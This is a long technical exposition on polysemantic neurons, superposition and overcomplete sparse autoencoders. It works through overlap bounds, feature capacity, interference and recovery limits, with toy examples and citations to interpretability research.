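# Polysemantic neurons and superposition in autoencoders with overcomplete hidden layers

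## Autoencoders wider than their input, and what it means for a unit to carry several features

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It has a hidden layer between the input and the output, and the values of the hidden units form a code for each input. Early autoencoders compressed data by using fewer hidden units than input dimensions. An overcomplete autoencoder has more hidden units than input dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs, now use overcomplete autoencoders to decompose the internal activations of language models. They hope that each hidden unit will represent one recognisable property of the data, but many units respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers disagree about why, and some of the confusion comes from comparing the number of properties with the width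 of the wrong layer.

### Encoder, decoder and the copying problem

Let the input x be a list of d numbers, and let the hidden layer have m units. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies a nonlinear function s to each unit separately:

h = s(Wx + b)

The decoder maps the code h back to the input space with a second matrix D and a second bias c:

x̂ = Dh + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the squared error small on average over the training examples:

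L = ‖x − x̂‖²

A common choice for s is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Column i of D is the direction that unit i adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

A low error means that the code has kept the information in the input, but the code may be no easier to understand than the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) illustrate this in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* with the case of m = d and no nonlinearity, where any invertible matrix W gives perfect reconstruction if D is its inverse. A sigmoid hardly changes this, because small weights keep every unit in the nearly linear part of its curve. With ReLU units and bounded inputs, a large bias keeps every unit active, and the decoder's bias cancels the constant this adds.

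When m is larger than d, even more choices of weights give exact reconstruction. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units that compute x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁. One decoder recovers x₁ as half the sum of units one and two, recovers x₂ as half their difference, and ignores unit three. Another reads x₁ directly from unit three and gets x₂ by subtracting unit three from unit one. Both are exact, and so is any weighted average of the two. Almost any other three directions would also allow exact reconstruction. Because the reconstruction error is zero in every case, minimising it does not favour units that match something in the data, and the directions a network learns depend largely on its random starting weights.

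The old remedy was a bottleneck, which makes m smaller than d so that the network cannot keep all the information in its input. A purely linear autoencoder with a bottleneck finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. For overcomplete layers, *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (2016) lists three other remedies: a penalty on hidden activity, a cap on the number of active units, and noise in the input.

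The usual extra term is the L1 penalty, which adds λ(|h₁| + … + |hₘ|) to the error, with λ setting its weight. It can favor one code over another that reconstructs equally well. Suppose x has two coordinates, each either 0 or 1. Code A gives each coordinate its own unit, while the two units of code B lie along the diagonals and compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. On the input (1, 0), |h₁| + |h₂| is 1 for code A and about 1.41 for code B. On (1, 1), it is 2 for code A and still about 1.41 for code B. The average penalty is therefore smaller for code A, whose units match the coordinates, only if the coordinates are both 1 in fewer than about 41 percent of the nonzero inputs. If the columns of D may grow, the network can halve every activity and double every column, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers usually fix the columns at length 1.

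A TopK rule keeps the k most active units on each input and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, code A reproduces (1, 0) exactly, while code B returns (0.5, 0.5). On (1, 1), code B is exact and code A is not.

Another method is to corrupt the input, for instance by setting random coordinates to zero, and train the network to produce the clean version. If two pixels always have equal brightness and the corruption blanks one of them, a network that copies its input returns the blank, whereas a network that has learned the regularity fills in the missing value from the other pixel. Vincent and colleagues trained these denoising autoencoders on patches of natural images, and they learned detectors for oriented edges, which ordinary autoencoders did not.

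Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in their review *Representation Learning* (2012), noted that few papers on sparse autoencoders used the L1 penalty, although it seemed the most natural choice. Many penalised the biases instead, or pushed each unit's average activity towards a small target such as 0.05. The L1 form became familiar in interpretability later. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders of this kind:

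h = ReLU(W(x − c) + b), x̂ = Dh + c, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ

Here the columns of D have length 1, and x is the list of activations of 512 neurons inside a small language model, rather than an image or a text. These activations were recorded 8 billion times. An autoencoder used this way is called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its hidden units are called latents, and the columns of D form its dictionary.

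### Features, dimensions and units

A feature is a property of the data that varies on its own, such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a wheel". In artificial data the experimenter decides what the features are. In a trained network any list of features is a hypothesis. The usual working assumption is that each feature adds its own direction to the activations:

x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f_N a_N

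The number fⱼ measures how strongly feature j is present, and is zero on most inputs if the features are sparse. The vector aⱼ is the feature's direction.

Here N is the number of features, d the number of input dimensions and m the number of hidden units. An autoencoder is overcomplete when m > d, whatever the value of N. Papers use these letters differently. For example, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses d for the number of features and m for the width of the layer that stores them. An overcomplete autoencoder can be in any of three situations.

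An overcomplete hidden layer has more units than input dimensions, but it can still have fewer units than there are features (d < m < N). Suppose five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon in a plane and the autoencoder has four hidden units, so d = 2, m = 4 and N = 5. Then either some unit responds to more than one feature, or some feature has no unit that responds to it.

**d < N ≤ m.** Shi and colleagues work through a case with three hidden units and three nonnegative features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each unit takes the inner product of the input with one feature direction and then applies a ReLU. When a single feature is present at strength t, its own unit receives t and the other two receive −t/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. Each unit therefore responds to only one feature, and the reconstruction is exact, even though three directions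 in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Reconstruction fails when features occur together. Two features present at equal strength are each recovered at half strength, and three at equal strength cancel to zero, so no decoder can distinguish them from an empty input.

Consider the case where the number of features N is at most the input dimension d, and the number of hidden units m is larger than d (N ≤ d < m). For example, two features lie along the two axes of a plane, and there are four hidden units. Two units would be enough to represent the features, and the other two could stay idle. If some units in a trained network still respond to both features, lack of capacity cannot be the reason.

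In the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, d was 512 and m ranged from 512 to 131,072. Nobody knows N, so it is unclear whether an SAE that still has shared latents has too few units for its features or more than enough. Much of the disagreement about wide autoencoders is about this question.

### Where the best-known toy model fits

The most cited work on shared units is a study of small artificial networks by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its network is also an autoencoder, but not an overcomplete one. The input is the list of feature values f itself. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix A maps the N features linearly into a hidden layer of d dimensions, with d smaller than N, and the transpose of the same matrix maps them back:

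x = Af, f̂ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b)

In one experiment, 20 features pass through 5 hidden dimensions, and in another, 80 pass through 20. The error weights each feature by an importance the experimenters assign to it.

The narrow hidden layer of this toy model corresponds to the *input* of an SAE. When the two networks are chained, the first compresses N features into d activations, and the second expands those activations into m latents to try to recover the features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe the analysis of real networks in much the same way, with many latent variables behind the data, fewer dimensions in the network, and sparse coding to undo the compression. The toy model therefore bears on how activations become compressed before they reach a wide autoencoder. It does not show whether features will also share latents in that autoencoder,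 because the latents have their own training objective and may outnumber the features.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. These examples don't establish why units become polysemantic.

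Features are in superposition when their directions are not perpendicular but their values can still be read back. Shi and colleagues test for this by requiring that every feature in the set have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover all of them to within a stated error. Elhage and colleagues use a simpler criterion, which is that there are more features than dimensions. The two usually agree, but two features at 80 degrees to each other in a three-dimensional space can pass Shi and colleagues' test while failing Elhage and colleagues' criterion.

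How well features can be recovered also depends on the decoder. For example, two features can be stored in a single number, x = f₁ − f₂, where each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A ReLU applied to x recovers the first feature and a ReLU applied to −x recovers the second, except when both are present and cancel. For p = 0.05, this readout accounts for about 95 percent of the variance of each feature. Shi and colleagues calculated that the best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear readouts could conclude that the features were absent.

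A rotation shows that polysemantic units do not require superposition. Two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so that unit one carries f₁ and unit two carries f₂. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The units then carry

h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both units now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic by the definition above. The two feature directions are still orthogonal, so each feature can be read without interference from the other, and the opposite rotation restores the original values exactly: f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. If there were three features in the plane, no rotation could give each its own axis.

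The reverse also happens in the example with three features at 120 degrees, where the features are in superposition in the two-dimensional input but each of the three hidden units is monosemantic. An SAE that worked perfectly on a language model would likewise have monosemantic hidden units, even though the features are in superposition in the model's activations.

Whether a rotation is harmless depends on the nonlinearity. The toy model's hidden layer is linear, so rotating it leaves AᵀA and every output unchanged. Its coordinates therefore have no special status, and asking what one of them means is not very useful. If the rotated units above had ReLUs, the feature values (0, 2) and (1, 1) would both produce the activities (0, 1.41), and later layers could not tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a nonlinearity has a privileged basis, meaning that the activation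 function makes the directions of the individual units special and may encourage features to line up with them, though they stress that this alignment is not guaranteed. They reserve the word "neuron" for units in a privileged basis.

Bricken and colleagues give another example of polysemanticity without superposition, one that does not involve rotation. In it, a single neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together and each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron does better. This result depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language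 models train on. With squared error, they note, the two solutions may tie or the monosemantic one may win, so the example does not carry over directly to autoencoders.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Overcomplete codes first attracted wide attention in the study of vision. Olshausen and Field had shown that a code trained to be sparse on natural images develops elements that resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they considered codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements of such a code are not independent, so many combinations can describe the same image, and the sparsity constraint favours using only the elements needed to describe it. Sparse coding amounts to an autoencoder with a linear decoder and a slow encoder that solves a new optimisation problem for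 every input. The autoencoders of the following decade replaced this optimisation with a single fast pass.

Others applied sparse coding to representations that a model had already learned. Klindt and colleagues trace this work back through studies of word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. In one 2015 study, Faruqui and colleagues asked people to pick the odd word out of groups taken from individual dimensions. People were right 57 percent of the time with the original dimensions and 71 percent of the time with sparse ones.

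Meanwhile, researchers studying image classifiers kept finding neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) credits Nguyen and colleagues (2016) and Olah and colleagues (2017) as perhaps the first to identify such neurons explicitly, and adds the example of an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Researchers usually collected the inputs that excited a neuron most and looked for a common theme, so deciding that the inputs were unrelated was always partly a human judgement.

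The toy models of 2022 offered a mechanism for polysemanticity, in which a network stores sparse features along overlapping directions. If networks do this, then finding those directions is the old problem of sparse dictionary learning. Following this reasoning, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Bricken and colleagues, also in 2023, trained SAEs on language models. Both groups drew on earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues analyzed in detail 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, and found most of the latents easier to interpret than the neurons.

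Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the premise in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on image and language models. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that nearly all of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) presented evidence on a similar point in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and inneratom-ai (2026) published a partly critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

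There are now four main explanations of shared units. Elhage and colleagues argue that features outnumber the available units, and that a network can reduce its error by storing several features along overlapping directions. Sharing may also be an accident of training, in which random starting weights link two features to one unit and training strengthens the link even though other units are free. Or sharing may be optimal under the sparsity objective, because on some data a code with shared units has a lower loss than a code with one unit per feature. Cammarata argues that most neurons already have one coherent function, and that observers mistook them for mixtures because weak tools and flawed architectures hid what their responses had in common.

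## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space, and what the overlap costs

The decoder of an overcomplete autoencoder has m columns, and each column is a direction in the d-dimensional input space. At most d directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so when m is larger than d some columns must overlap. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

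The encoder has a similar limitation. Before the nonlinearity, its m units hold the values Wx + b, which depend on only d inputs. To raise the value of unit i alone, x would have to change in a direction perpendicular to the weights of every other unit. If those weights span the input space, as they nearly always do when m exceeds d, no such direction exists, and any change in x that raises one unit's value also shifts the values of others. A ReLU can set the unwanted shifts to zero if they are small.

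### The least possible overlap

Let v₁, …, v_M be unit vectors in d dimensions, with M larger than d. They may be the decoder's columns (M = m) or the feature directions (M = N). If V is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then VᵀV is an M × M table of their overlaps, with ones on the diagonal. We can derive a lower limit on the total squared overlap in four steps.

1. The diagonal of VᵀV adds up to M, and so do its eigenvalues.
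2. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues differ from zero, and none is negative.
3. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d numbers that add up to M have squares that add up to at least M²/d.
4. The ones on the diagonal contribute M to this total, and the overlaps between different directions contribute the rest.

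Σ_{i≠j} (vᵢ·vⱼ)² ≥ M²/d − M = M(M − d)/d

The sum counts each pair twice, so it has M(M − 1) terms. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root of the average squared overlap, which gives the Welch bound:

max |vᵢ·vⱼ| ≥ √( (M − d) / (d(M − 1)) )

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.041, which corresponds to an angle of 87.6 degrees. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/√512, or about 0.044, so on average random directions are almost as far apart as any arrangement allows. But among the 8.4 million pairs that 4,096 random directions form, the largest overlap is around 0.23.

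The total squared overlap is smallest exactly when the d eigenvalues are equal. The directions then form a tight frame, meaning VVᵀ is M/d times the identity matrix. No part of the space is more crowded than another, because the squared inner products of any unit vector with the M directions add up to M/d. We can also rebuild any vector x from its inner products with the directions: x = (d/M) Σ (x·vᵢ)vᵢ.

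The five directions to the corners of a regular pentagon are a tight frame in the plane. Each direction overlaps two others by 0.309 and the remaining two by −0.809. The squared overlaps add up to 1.5 for each direction and 7.5 for all five, which equals 5 × 3 / 2. But the pentagon does not reach the Welch bound, which is 0.612 for five directions in a plane. A tight frame reaches the bound only if it is also equiangular, meaning that every pair overlaps by the same amount apart from sign. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other reach it, with an overlap of −1/2 for every pair. Five directions in a plane cannot, because two of the five lines through them are always within 36 degrees of each other, so their overlap is at least 0.809 in absolute value.

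A low total squared overlap does not guarantee a usable set of directions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the example of several copies of one set of perpendicular axes. Eight copies of the 512 axes make 4,096 directions with a total squared overlap of 28,672, which is the minimum. But every direction has seven duplicates, so no decoder could tell which of the eight features on an axis was present.

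### How many directions fit at a fixed tolerance

The Welch bound limits the number of directions M only when the permitted overlap μ is below 1/√d, the value the bound approaches as M grows. In 512 dimensions, this threshold is about 0.044, and at most 2,827 directions can keep every overlap within 0.04.

For looser tolerances, choosing directions at random gives a lower bound on how many can fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard construction that sets each of a direction's d coordinates to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss. The overlap of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds the tolerance μ in size with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). M directions form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds μ is less than M² exp(−dμ²/2). If M is no larger than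 exp(dμ²/4), this probability is below 1, so some outcome of the coin tosses keeps every pair within the tolerance.

With μ = 0.3, this argument guarantees about 100,000 directions in 512 dimensions and about 10 billion in 1,024. Doubling the dimension squares the guaranteed number, which is why people say a space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the tolerance μ shrinks, because the exponent contains μ². With μ = 0.1, the formula yields fewer than four directions in 512 dimensions, where 512 perpendicular axes already fit. In 4,096 dimensions it yields about 28,000. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping every pair of directions apart does not ensure that a decoder can recover the features from a sum of several directions, so these figures do not measure how many features are recoverable.

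### Signal and interference

Suppose that the activations are a sum of features, x = f₁a₁ + … + f_N a_N, and that a linear readout estimates feature i by taking the inner product of x with some vector rᵢ. The result has two parts:

rᵢ·x = (rᵢ·aᵢ)fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (rᵢ·aⱼ)fⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Row i of a sparse autoencoder's encoder is a readout of this kind.

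Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout vector and the other features' directions, not directly on the overlap between the feature directions themselves. For example, the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, but the readouts r₁ = (1, −0.75) and r₂ = (0, 1.25) recover both features exactly because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues use this distinction to explain why the encoder and decoder weights of one latent can point in different directions. The decoder column describes what the feature adds to the activations, and the encoder row describes how to measure it. Exact recovery in this example requires readout vectors of length 1.25, which amplify any noise in x.

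Using separate readout vectors cannot remove the interference when there are more features than dimensions. Borobia and colleagues prove that the minimum N(N − d)/d applies to every linear readout that returns each feature at full strength, whatever the lengths and angles of the vectors. The proof resembles the one above. The matrix of inner products between readouts and feature directions has ones on its diagonal but rank at most d, so its other entries cannot all be small.

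A readout can reduce interference by returning the features at reduced strength. In the pentagon example, with five uncorrelated features of mean 0 and variance 1, reading each feature along its own direction gives a total expected squared error of 7.5, all from interference. Multiplying every reading by 2/5 reduces the interference error to 1.2 but adds 1.8 of error from the weakened signal, for a total of 3. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can have a total error below N − d, which is also 3 here.

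Borobia and colleagues calculated the average squared interference, under the best full-strength readout, for each of 24 dictionaries from published sparse autoencoders and 16 weight matrices from a language model. It was between 1.006 and 1.20 times the minimum. For random directions in sets of the same size, the ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had ratios between 1.004 and 1.007, lower than those trained on the real model at all ten layers compared. The extra overlap therefore seems to come from what the model learned, although this comparison covers only one model. The overlap may also do little harm, because the measure weights every pair of features equally, however rarely the two occur together.

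Measured overlaps also depend on the choice of coordinates. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the hidden activations of trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix and adjusted the following layer so that the predictions stayed the same. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the cosine between the activations for two images changed by 0.13 on average. The same operation changes the angles between feature directions, and in the two-feature example above it could make the two directions perpendicular. It cannot make more than d features perpendicular at once, so the lower limits on overlap hold in any coordinates.

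### What a threshold removes and what it costs

Suppose that no two feature directions overlap by more than 0.05, that eight features are active with strength 1, and that we read each feature along its own direction. An inactive feature's reading then contains at most 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 of interference. For an active feature, the seven others shift its reading by at most 0.35, so it lies between 0.65 and 1.35.

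A bias of −0.4 followed by a ReLU sets every inactive feature to zero, but it also subtracts 0.4 from every active one. A feature of strength 1 then has an output between 0.25 and 0.95, depending on the interference. Without interference the output is 0.6, and multiplying it by 1/0.6 restores the correct strength. This correction fails for weaker features. Even without interference, a feature of strength 0.7 comes out as 0.3 after the bias and 0.5 after the rescaling, and one of strength 0.4 or less disappears. Under the worst interference, only features stronger than 0.75 produce a nonzero output.

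A TopK rule avoids the subtraction. With k = 8, it keeps the eight largest readings unchanged, and here those belong to the eight active features. These readings still contain interference of up to 0.35. The rule also works this well only if k matches the number of active features.

Adding more active features eventually makes any threshold fail. With k active features, an inactive feature can read as high as kμ, and an active one as low as 1 − (k − 1)μ. At μ = 0.05, a threshold fits between the two for up to ten active features. With eleven, an inactive feature can reach 0.55 and an active one can drop to 0.5. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove that, for features that are either present or absent, the limit of about 1/(2μ) active features is exact for equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions. Since μ is close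 to 1/√d when there are many more directions than dimensions, the number of active features such a code is guaranteed to handle grows only as √d.

In the worst case, all the interfering features shift a reading in the same direction, but usually their effects partly cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where the overlap between every pair of directions has magnitude 1/7. The worst-case guarantee covers up to three active features. Their example has six, and a threshold of 6/7 still separates them from the 44 inactive ones.

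For random directions in d dimensions, the typical interference from k active features of strength 1 is √(k/d), rather than k times the largest overlap. With eight active features in 512 dimensions, it is 0.125, a quarter of a threshold of 0.5. With 4,096 features in all, a normal approximation gives at least one false activation on about one input in eight. With 16 active features, the typical interference rises to 0.18, and the same threshold gives nine or ten false activations per input. How well a threshold works therefore depends heavily on sparsity, even when the directions stay the same.

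### Three directions in a plane

In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, a ReLU recovers a single active feature exactly, without any bias, because every overlap is negative and feature values are never negative. If the first feature could take the value −1, the inputs to the ReLU for the other two would each be +1/2, and the ReLU would not remove either false signal.

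Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to show what such a code loses. They assign red, green and blue to the three directions, so each colour becomes a point in the plane. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point, because the salmon only adds 2/3 to each component and equal amounts of the three directions cancel. White and black land on the same point for the same reason.

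When at most two features are active, the point determines the colour uniquely, but a decoder may still fail to find it. Suppose red and green both have strength 1. The ReLU readout returns only half of each. A sparse-optimisation decoder instead considers all the nonnegative combinations that produce the observed point and picks the one whose strengths have the smallest sum. Here the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any t ≥ 0, and the sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). When all three features are active, the point no longer determines the colour, and the optimisation also returns the wrong answer.

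### The width needed to recover k active features

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of at most k active features, with values between −1 and 1, to within an error ε. Random directions work if every overlap is below ε/k, because k active features then produce at most ε of interference. Substituting μ = ε/k into the earlier count of random directions shows that a width of order (k²/ε²) log N is sufficient.

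They also prove that a linear readout cannot do much better, even with readout vectors that differ from the feature directions. If the layer is too narrow, the matrix of inner products between readouts and feature directions has low rank, and a theorem of Noga Alon implies that some pair of features interferes by more than ε/k. The same holds within any sufficiently large subset of the features. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, there are then so many such pairs that at least one readout receives this much interference from each of 2k or more features. At least k of those features interfere with the same sign, and if k of them are active and no other features are, the error exceeds ε. For a fixed ε, the width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(N/k).

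Sparse optimisation needs much less width than a linear readout. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order k log(N/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features exactly if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. Among all feature values that reproduce x, the decoder chooses those whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Unlike a linear readout, it considers all the features together. When a feature accounts for part of x, it also accounts for the false signals it causes elsewhere, so the decoder can discount them.

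Adding a ReLU does not close this gap. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the linear readout leaves essentially the same lower limit for features that are either present or absent. If the output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the linear reading must already be higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it. The nonlinearity can clean up readings that a threshold separates, as in the example with eight active features, but it cannot separate readings that overlap. This result applies to the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which is one linear map followed by such a function.

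The factor k² comes from requiring the readout to work for every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the feature directions at random. The same kind of linear readout then succeeds with high probability at a width of order k log N. The constants widen the gap further. For 4,096 features with eight active, an error of at most 0.5, a failure probability of 1 percent and no noise, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 870. The random construction that works for every combination needs about 10,900 dimensions, more than the 4,096 needed to give each feature its own. With a million features, the widths are about 1,220 and 16,500, so the stronger guarantee saves space only when the number of features is very large.

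The relevant figure for a trained network depends on its features. Vompa's result assumes random directions, but a network may place features that often occur together in similar directions, and their interference would then add up instead of cancelling. Vompa also notes that a language model could in principle store features more densely than a standard sparse autoencoder can decode, because transformers can decode iteratively. Vompa's design, IHT-SAE, therefore has an encoder that repeatedly compares its reconstruction with the input and corrects its estimate.

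### Feature capacity

The total squared overlap describes a whole set of directions. To see how much room a single feature has, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

Cᵢ = (aᵢ·aᵢ)² / Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)²

where the sum includes j = i. The directions may have any length, and a feature with a zero vector has capacity 0. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and any overlap lowers it. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have capacity 1/2 each, three at 120 degrees have 2/3 each, and five in a pentagon have 2/5 each.

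In all three cases, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions that the features occupy. They can never add up to more. The proof looks at the list of overlaps between feature i and every feature, itself included:

1. There are N such lists, each with N entries. They are the rows of AᵀA, where A has the feature directions as its columns, so they all lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions.
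2. Divide list i by its length to get a unit vector in that subspace. Its i-th entry, squared, is the capacity Cᵢ.
3. No unit vector in the subspace can have a squared i-th entry larger than hᵢ, the squared length of the projection of the i-th coordinate axis onto the subspace. Hence Cᵢ ≤ hᵢ.
4. The numbers h₁, …, h_N add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most d.

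Borobia and colleagues call the same number hᵢ the leverage of feature i, and show that the best full-strength linear readout of the feature has a total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1. For a feature in the pentagon, hᵢ is 2/5, so the interference is 1.5, which matches the overlaps above. Unlike capacity, leverage does not change under the invertible changes of coordinates that Cain studied.

The sum rule also applies to the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. If 4,096 decoder columns share 512 dimensions, their average capacity is at most 1/8, and with 131,072 columns it is at most 1/256. The bound falls because widening the hidden layer adds columns without adding dimensions. Each latent can still respond to a single feature, because capacity depends only on the directions and not on sparsity or the nonlinearity. For example, the three features at 120 degrees each have capacity 2/3, but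 a ReLU still recovers them perfectly when they occur one at a time.

Scherlis and colleagues show that, for a linear readout of uncorrelated features with equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is the squared correlation between feature i and the value read along that feature's direction. A feature in the pentagon therefore shares 40 percent of its variance with that value.

Some arrangements waste capacity. Two features at 60 degrees in a plane have a capacity of 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6 out of 2. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a set of directions uses the full capacity only if it splits into mutually perpendicular groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace, as a tight frame is. Within a group, a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction, so features can have unequal shares. They also prove that any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to d are possible.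 With four features in a plane, for example, one could have a whole dimension and the other three a third each, or all four could have half. Which division occurs depends on how much each feature contributes to the loss.

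## The view that units are shared because features outnumber them

When features outnumber units, a network can leave some features out or let several share a unit. Elhage and colleagues argue that sharing gives the lower error when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. On this view, shared units are a sign of good training. Scherlis and colleagues defend a similar position with a theory of how a network divides a limited number of dimensions among its features.

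### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features compete for one dimension, and each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The shared code is the earlier x = f₁ − f₂, read with ReLU(x) for the first feature and ReLU(−x) for the second. A dedicated code stores only f₁ and always returns 0 for f₂. There are four possible inputs:

| Features present | Probability | Stored x | Shared code returns | Squared error, shared | Squared error, dedicated |
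|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The average error is 2p² for the shared code and p(1 − p) + p² = p for the dedicated one. At p = 0.05, these are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing cuts the error by a factor of ten. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5.

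Shi and colleagues note that this comparison is slightly unfair to the dedicated code, because its decoder could return the average value p for the dropped feature instead of 0. That lowers its error to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point to 1/3. The shared code's decoder can also return averages. When x = 0, both features are present with probability q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), and otherwise both are absent. A decoder that returns q for each feature in this case has a total error of 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is below p(1 − p) for every p under 0.5. At p = 0.05, the two errors are 0.00499 and 0.0475. A ReLU with slope 1 − q and bias q produces these outputs.

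Sharing a unit does not reduce a linear decoder's total error below that of dropping one feature. To recover the first feature, the decoder would have to return 0 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and these three points do not lie on a line. The best line leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, for a total error of p(1 − p), the same as if one feature were dropped and replaced by its average. Whenever one feature appears alone, a linear decoder also changes its estimate of the other, so its error is roughly proportional to p. The ReLU decoder fails only when both features appear, so its error is proportional to p².

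### What the tied autoencoder learns

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder described earlier to see whether gradient descent finds such codes. The network is "tied", meaning that its decoder reuses the encoder's matrix. Each feature's importance Iᵢ weights its error:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

In the experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, importance fell by 30 percent from each feature to the next. When every feature was always present, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became rarer. It first paired less important features in opposite directions, as in x = f₁ − f₂, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. When features were very rare, even the most important ones shared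 dimensions with others.

The loss explains the difference. For very rare features, the inputs that matter most are those with a single active feature. If that feature has strength 1, their contribution to the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖aᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(aⱼ·aᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to reconstruct the active feature, and the second is the loss from interference with inactive ones. Elhage and colleagues call the corresponding effects feature benefit and interference. In the linear network, the second sum contains (aⱼ·aᵢ)² instead, so every overlap adds to the loss. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing, and a negative bias removes the effect of small positive ones.

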